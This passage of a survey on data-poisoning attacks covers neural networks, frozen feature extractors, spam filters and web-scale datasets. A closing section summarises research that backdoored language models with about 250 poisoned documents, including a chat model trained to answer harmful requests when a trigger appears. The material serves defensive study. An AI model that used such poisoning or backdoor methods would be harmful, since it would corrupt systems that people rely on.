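| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.0 | 248% | 6.1 | 12.1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 98% | 9.6 | 23.8 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 129% | 13.7 | 18.3 | 5.5 | 17.2 |
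| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.8 | 108% | 13.2 | 20.2 | 4.4 | 14.3 |

With 3% poison, gradient cancelling did several times as much damage as TGDA, so poor optimisation explains much of TGDA's weakness. Attackers can also do most of the harm without reaching the target. With 10% poison, far below the threshold, logistic regression lost 63.8 of the 70.9 points it would have lost at the target.

On the MNIST networks, 3% poison did less than 40% of the damage that the target weights do. Interpolation may be part of the reason. The target weights fit many clean images badly, and the poison makes them a stationary point by cancelling the clean images' gradient. A flexible network can often reach a lower loss by fitting both the clean images and the poison, and because the defender retrains from scratch, training can end at those weights instead. For logistic regression the loss is convex, so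 no weights have a lower loss than the target once the gradients cancel.

### Impossible images and defences

The large numbers in the table depend partly on images that nobody could submit. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned MNIST images to the range of the clean ones, the attack lost much of its strength. They also tested Sever, the gradient-based defence described earlier, which removed as many points as the attacker had added. The table gives the drop in accuracy with 3% poison:

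| Model | Unclipped | Clipped | Clipped, with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Three-layer network | 6.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Convolutional network | 9.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

The clipped attack did more damage than TGDA even against Sever. A defender who didn't know the true poisoned fraction would have to guess how many points to remove. But the attacker knew the clean training data and the architecture, and every retraining run started from the same random seed. A network that starts from different random weights may reach parameters the attacker hadn't planned for.

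In the 2022 experiments, a filter that removes high-loss points gave almost no protection against TGDA. Removing 3% of the training points reduced the convolutional network's accuracy drop only from 1.11 to 1.10 points. We would expect this if the network had fit the poisoned points, unlike the linear models under the basic min-max attack.

Lu and colleagues tested partition voting with 0.8% poison, close to the amount its certificates cover on MNIST, and got mixed results. With 1,200 parts, the attack reduced the accuracy of the voting version of logistic regression by 4.7 points instead of 8.3, and the voting version ended up more accurate than the undefended model. For the convolutional network, voting reduced the drop in accuracy from 2.8 points to 1.7. But splitting the data had already lowered that network's accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%, so the poisoned network was still more accurate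 without voting, at roughly 96.4% against 93.9%.

### Poisoning a layer on top of pre-trained features

Many developers now take a feature extractor that someone else has trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, freeze its weights and train a single linear layer on their own data, instead of training a whole image network. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the extractor was trustworthy. They poisoned only the data used to train the linear layer.

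Training only the last layer gives a linear model like those in the earlier sections. Its loss is convex, and with 512 or 2,048 features for 50,000 training images, it is much less able to interpolate than a full network. The Dogfish task from 2017 already used this setup.

Lu and colleagues tested two extractors on CIFAR-10. One had learned from the CIFAR-10 images themselves without their labels, and the other from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The attacker added 1,500 images, or 3%, with labels that matched the clean images they started from:

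| Attack, 3% poison | Drop with the CIFAR-10 extractor | Drop with the ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cancelling, any pixel values | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Gradient cancelling, images close to clean ones | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| TGDA, images close to clean ones | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Poisoned features inserted directly | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| Feature matching, stricter | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| Feature matching, looser | 12.4 | 33.5 |

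Accuracy without poison was 89.7% and 93.0%. In the first row, the poisoned images were visual noise with pixel values about 100 times larger than normal at this budget, so any check for valid inputs would catch them. When the attacker had to keep the images close to clean ones and within the valid range, the attack did almost no damage.

In practice, an attacker cannot insert poisoned features directly, because the defender computes the features from images, but harmful features can serve as targets for altering images. Feature matching first finds these targets by gradient cancelling. For each target, it takes the clean image with the nearest features and alters it until its features come close to the target, with a penalty for changes to the image. The looser version in the table uses a smaller penalty.

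The ImageNet extractor was more vulnerable in almost every comparison. But about 10% of the feature-matching images for that extractor had pixel values outside the normal range, so a simple filter would remove some of the poison. Lu and colleagues don't report how much damage the rest would do.

The min-max certificate could apply to this setting if the defender filters the features. Every image produces some feature vector, so a bound that covers all feature vectors inside the filter also covers every image that passes it. The bound would probably be loose because it would also cover features that no plausible image produces, just as the bound on text is looser because it covers fractional word counts. The difference between 36.6 points for inserted features and 2.5 to 12.4 for realistic images suggests how loose the bound could be, although those features didn't have to pass a filter.

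### Perturbing the whole training set

Some reported accuracy drops are far larger than these, but they mostly come from a different problem, in which someone slightly alters all or nearly all of the training images. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced a prominent method for this. People who publish photographs add faint noise to them to keep anyone from training a useful model on them.

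The noise is designed to make training easier. The person adding it and the model both minimise the same training loss:

minimise over θ and δ: the average of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)

where each image x gets its own small perturbation δ. The noise ends up carrying information about the label, so the model learns to read the noise and largely ignores the picture. Training loss becomes very low. New photographs lack the noise, and the model fails on them.

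Lu and colleagues compared this method in 2022 with a version of TGDA that perturbs the training images to maximise the training loss. The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the share of perturbed images grows:

| Share of training images perturbed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that minimises training loss | 95.0% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% | 86.9% | 19.9% |
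| TGDA, maximising training loss | 95.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 16.7% |

Almost all of the damage comes in the last step. As long as one image in five is clean, the network can learn the classes, and the noise does little harm. Poisoning 60% of the images, which corresponds to ε = 150% in the terms used for added poison, lowers accuracy by only about 3 points. When Lu and colleagues used the same noise as ordinary poison with ε = 3%, ResNet-18 lost 0.19 points, compared with 5.54 under TGDA with held-out loss.

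The person adding the noise controls every training image, whereas in an indiscriminate attack the large majority of the training data is clean. The fall from 95% to 20% therefore doesn't show that a small amount of poison can drastically reduce a network's accuracy. The two rows also aren't perfectly comparable, because the noise in the first row has a size limit and the changes in the second do not.

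The table also shows that the training loss can be a poor guide to the test loss when no clean points remain. One method makes the training loss as low as possible and the other tries to make it high, yet both leave the network nearly useless. Step (ii) of the min-max derivation limits the loss on clean training points, and here there are none. An operator watching the training loss for signs of an attack would not detect the first method.

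Such noise may fail to protect the photographs. Lu and colleagues mention criticism that it offers "a false sense of security", and in 2024 they found that Huang and colleagues' method was much less effective when the defender trained only a linear layer on a frozen extractor. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) examines one family of methods for perturbing training data.

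### Targeted attacks on the same networks

Networks that suffer only modest damage from indiscriminate attacks can still be vulnerable to targeted ones. In September 2026, Xu and colleagues reported targeted attacks on ResNet-18 that made imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images and kept their labels. The attacks aimed to make the network assign each of 100 test photographs of planes to each of the nine wrong classes. The network gave the attacker's chosen answer in 79% of trials on average, but the success rate was below 40% for about 17% of the pairs of photograph and target class.

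Changing thousands of predictions is much harder than changing one, because an indiscriminate attacker has to shift decisions throughout the input space, while a targeted attacker can concentrate the whole budget on the region around one image. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that availability attacks typically require broader access to the data.

Xu and colleagues also found a new use for the reachability threshold τ. To estimate how much poison the attack would need without running it, they take a clean network, change its weights by one gradient step just large enough to make it misclassify a chosen image, and compute τ for the resulting weights. Images with a low τ need protection. Their success rates are for single images, however, and don't measure average accuracy.

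### Removing the poison after training

A defender who discovers the poisoned images after training can delete them and train again. This removes their influence completely but may take a lot of computation for a large network. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve a similar result by adjusting the trained weights, for example by continuing to train on the remaining clean images.

For an SVM or a linear layer with regularisation, continued training works in principle. The loss on the clean data has a single minimum, so training from the poisoned weights reaches the same weights as training from scratch.

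There is no such guarantee for a network that interpolates. It may already fit the clean images almost perfectly, so that their loss and the gradient that should correct the weights are both close to zero. The network can then keep making errors on new images however long the defender continues training. The min-max attacker faces a similar difficulty, since a training loss near zero also gives no direction for causing damage.

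Unlearning also requires the defender to know which images are poisoned. Using Sever to identify them was only partly successful in the 2023 experiments. Exact removal takes less computation with partition voting, because each image influences only one of the voting models. Removing 100 poisoned images from a vote among 1,200 models requires retraining at most 100 models.

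## Observation: poisoning of systems in use

The best-documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory are attacks on spam filters. Webmail providers train these filters partly on users' reports of what is and isn't spam, so anyone with an account can contribute to the training data.

### Campaigns against spam filters

In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues described spammers who used bots to control large collections of compromised web mail accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. According to the paper's abstract, the false votes caused filters to mislabel spam as legitimate, so the spammers could send from the same internet addresses for longer.

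Google later described the same tactic. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research, counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018. In each, spammers reported massive numbers of spam emails as "not spam". The account is first-hand, but it omits most of what we would need to judge the attacks, including the number of false reports, their share of the training data and any change in the filter's error rate.

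The spammers presumably wanted their own mail delivered, which would make a filter miss more spam but not necessarily block more legitimate mail. These campaigns therefore fall somewhere between targeted and indiscriminate poisoning. As far as Bursztein describes them, they also relied on the volume of false labels rather than on carefully chosen content.

A search of research preprints found no public, real-world case of an attacker using a min-max attack or any other optimised poison. The search did not cover news archives or incident databases, so such a case may exist.

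Bursztein recommends that the provider limit how many examples each user contributes, compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and require the new one to perform well on a curated set of emails before launch. The limit forces an attacker to use more accounts, which the spammers of 2011 already had. The curated set serves the same purpose as the trusted data discussed earlier.

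### What real attackers know

The attacker in the formal game knows the clean training data, the filter and the learner. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could access. The training data was closed to outsiders in 71.6% of cases and public in 6.6%. The model was closed in 75.5% and public in 7.7%. Only 1.8% of respondents gave outsiders access to all of the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. About a quarter of respondents left at least one of these questions unanswered.

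An outsider may still learn enough to attack. Almost a third of respondents let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs, and an attacker could train a substitute model on those pairs. The attacker can also do damage against most filters despite getting some details wrong, such as the loss function in the 2018 Enron experiments.

Gmail would be harder to imitate than the defender in those experiments. Bursztein lists a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and several undisclosed techniques, all working together. Poison built against the linear classifier might have little effect on the combined decision.

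### How much training data an attacker can control

Most of the experiments on linear classifiers and neural networks allow the attacker up to 3% poison. How hard that is depends on the size of the dataset. For Enron, 3% is 124 emails, which one person could send in a day, but for a dataset of 400 million images it is 12 million images.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an outsider could get data into collections of this size. Publishers often release a large image dataset as a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names in the list expire, and whoever registers them next decides which images later users receive. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images. The table gives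 their estimates for a budget of $1,000:

| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |

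All of these shares are below 1%. For LAION-400M, even controlling every expired domain would not be enough to reach 1%. The attacker is also more restricted than in the formal game, because they can replace images but can't add entries or change captions.

Such small shares are enough for a targeted attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated one on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model then misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The researchers did not measure average accuracy.

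Carlini and colleagues also proposed, as a defence, that publishers include a cryptographic hash of each image so that users can detect replacements. Six of the ten datasets they originally studied adopted integrity checks. Three later datasets were released without hashes, even though the attack was already public.

Companies' own datasets often contain little or no public data. In the 2023 survey, 30.3% of respondents used no training data from public sources and another 20.4% used less than 10%. Through public sources, an attacker could control at most the public share of a dataset. If 5% of a company's data is public, an attacker who wants ε = 3% has to control more than half of that public data. An attacker might also be able to poison data from customers or hired labellers.

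The survey also compared practice with an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers. Thirteen of them let the attacker alter 10–30% of the training data, and the other three allowed more. A limit of 3% is modest by comparison. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, so poison could also reach them through someone else's training data. The experiments on pre-trained feature extractors did not cover this possibility.

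An attacker often has either the knowledge or the control that the game assumes, but not both. Anyone can download a public image dataset, but controlling 3% of it is very difficult. A spammer with thousands of accounts may supply a noticeable share of a mail provider's reports without seeing the rest of the training data. An employee or contractor is more likely to have both.

### Poisoning language models with 250 documents

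Some attacks may not require control of a given percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models, which learn to predict text from huge collections of documents. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch.

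Souly and colleagues trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice as much text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which gave 72 models. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

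Each model answered 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and the attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised the answers' perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably worse. The increase exceeded 200 for every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with 600 million, yet 250 documents were enough to poison either one. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models much harder to poison.

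The gibberish attack, which Souly and colleagues call a denial-of-service attack, is a backdoor rather than indiscriminate poisoning. It was designed to let the model behave normally when the trigger is absent, so it doesn't show that 250 documents can lower a language model's general accuracy.

Their fine-tuning experiments give some direct evidence on this point. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. On standard language benchmarks, the poisoned model did about as well as one fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

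One likely reason so few documents are enough is that the trigger phrase is absent from the clean data, so no clean document teaches the model to respond to it differently. An indiscriminate attacker has to change the model's answers to ordinary prompts, and training on the clean documents counteracts that change. If 3% of the training data had to be poisoned, an attacker would need about 4.6 million documents of similar length for the largest model.

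That would be hard to achieve through public sources. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, partly because bad edits can end up in a saved copy before moderators undo them. That is more than enough for a model trained only on Wikipedia, but it would be only about 0.27% of the text in Dolma, a typical mixed dataset for language models.

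Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally carry out before release, and they tested no model above 13 billion parameters. In a separate experiment with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

The literature search did not cover 2026 experiments on degrading language models without a trigger, so evidence on how much poisoned data this requires may already exist.

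### Surveys and incident databases

Surveys disagree widely about how common poisoning is. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only two of them (1.4% of the sample) described poisoning. One wrote vaguely of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other reported that employees labeling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models.

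The labellers' sabotage is the closest of these cases to indiscriminate poisoning. Unlike the spammers, the labellers had a reason to make the model worse in general. They could also see the data they were labelling and may have handled a large share of it. But they changed existing labels instead of adding points, and the survey gives no figure for the damage.

A much larger survey in 2025 produced a much higher figure, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), with 26% of 3,001 security managers in the United States and the United Kingdom working for organisations that had suffered data poisoning. Censuswide ran the survey for ISMS.online, also known as IO, which sells security and privacy compliance software. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that people had previously thought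 such attacks "more theoretical than widespread".

Poisoning may have become more common in three years, but the two surveys also measured different things. In 2022, respondents described incidents in their own words, and the researchers decided which ones counted as poisoning. Nine other replies were too vague to classify, but counting them all as poisoning would have raised the share to only 8%. IO's definition covers hidden backdoors, sabotaged performance and manipulated outcomes, so its 26% doesn't show how many organisations suffered a general loss of accuracy. IO also has a commercial interest in a high figure.

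Incident databases are poorly suited to this kind of attack, although they should provide firmer evidence in general because they record individual cases. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, published in August 2026, draws on 7,714 incidents involving language models. Of the 6,639 with usable labels, 6,297 came from public databases of software vulnerabilities, which mostly describe exploits, data leaks and the patches that fix them. The other 342 came from a collection based on news reports. A spam filter that gradually gets worse would probably not appear in either kind of source, because it has no patch and is unlikely to make the news.

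The other collections are smaller. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts the AI Incident Database at 1,366 incidents in March 2026, including every kind of harm and failure. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, held 26 attack scenarios from 2016 to 2024 when *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) collected its data. According to Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), the reporting of AI security incidents still lacks practical standards.

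### Telling an attack from a fault

A backdoor leaves a trigger that investigators can look for, and a targeted attack often has an obvious beneficiary. Indiscriminate poisoning may leave only a higher error rate, which has many ordinary causes, such as labelling mistakes, records duplicated thousands of times, and changes in the data after a new product launches.

One respondent in the 2022 survey described a case that looked like poisoning. A single family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the previous one, which affected the new model's release. The cause turned out to be a badly configured filter, but the company might have recorded an attack if it hadn't discovered this.

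Carlini and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for past attacks on image datasets. They looked for domains that had new owners and now served different images. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. Its new owner was a domain squatter whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. Anyone who downloaded those images for training would have received advertisements paired with unrelated captions, although nobody had set out to poison the dataset.

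They found no domain in LAION-400M that matched this pattern. But about 183 million of its images had changed at least slightly within a year of release, and they could inspect only a few thousand domains by hand. An attacker who replaced 41,000 images would have altered one image for every 4,500 that had changed for other reasons.

The records therefore both undercount and overcount poisoning, and nobody knows which error is larger. They miss attacks that organisations never notice, and they include faults that organisations mistake for attacks, especially when a survey doesn't ask for details.

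Because some attacks go undetected, the record also over-represents conspicuous ones, such as mass false reporting or a labeller who stops working. Optimised poison can pass the defender's filters, and a small amount may raise the error rate by no more than its normal month-to-month variation. The lack of publicly reported min-max attacks could therefore mean that nobody uses them or that victims rarely recognise them.

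Attackers may also have little reason to use them. In the 2022 survey, practitioners who considered poisoning irrelevant to their work most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, and several doubted that anyone would want to try. A spammer gains more from getting particular messages delivered than from making a filter worse for everyone, and can do this with false "not spam" reports, which require no access to the training data and no optimisation.
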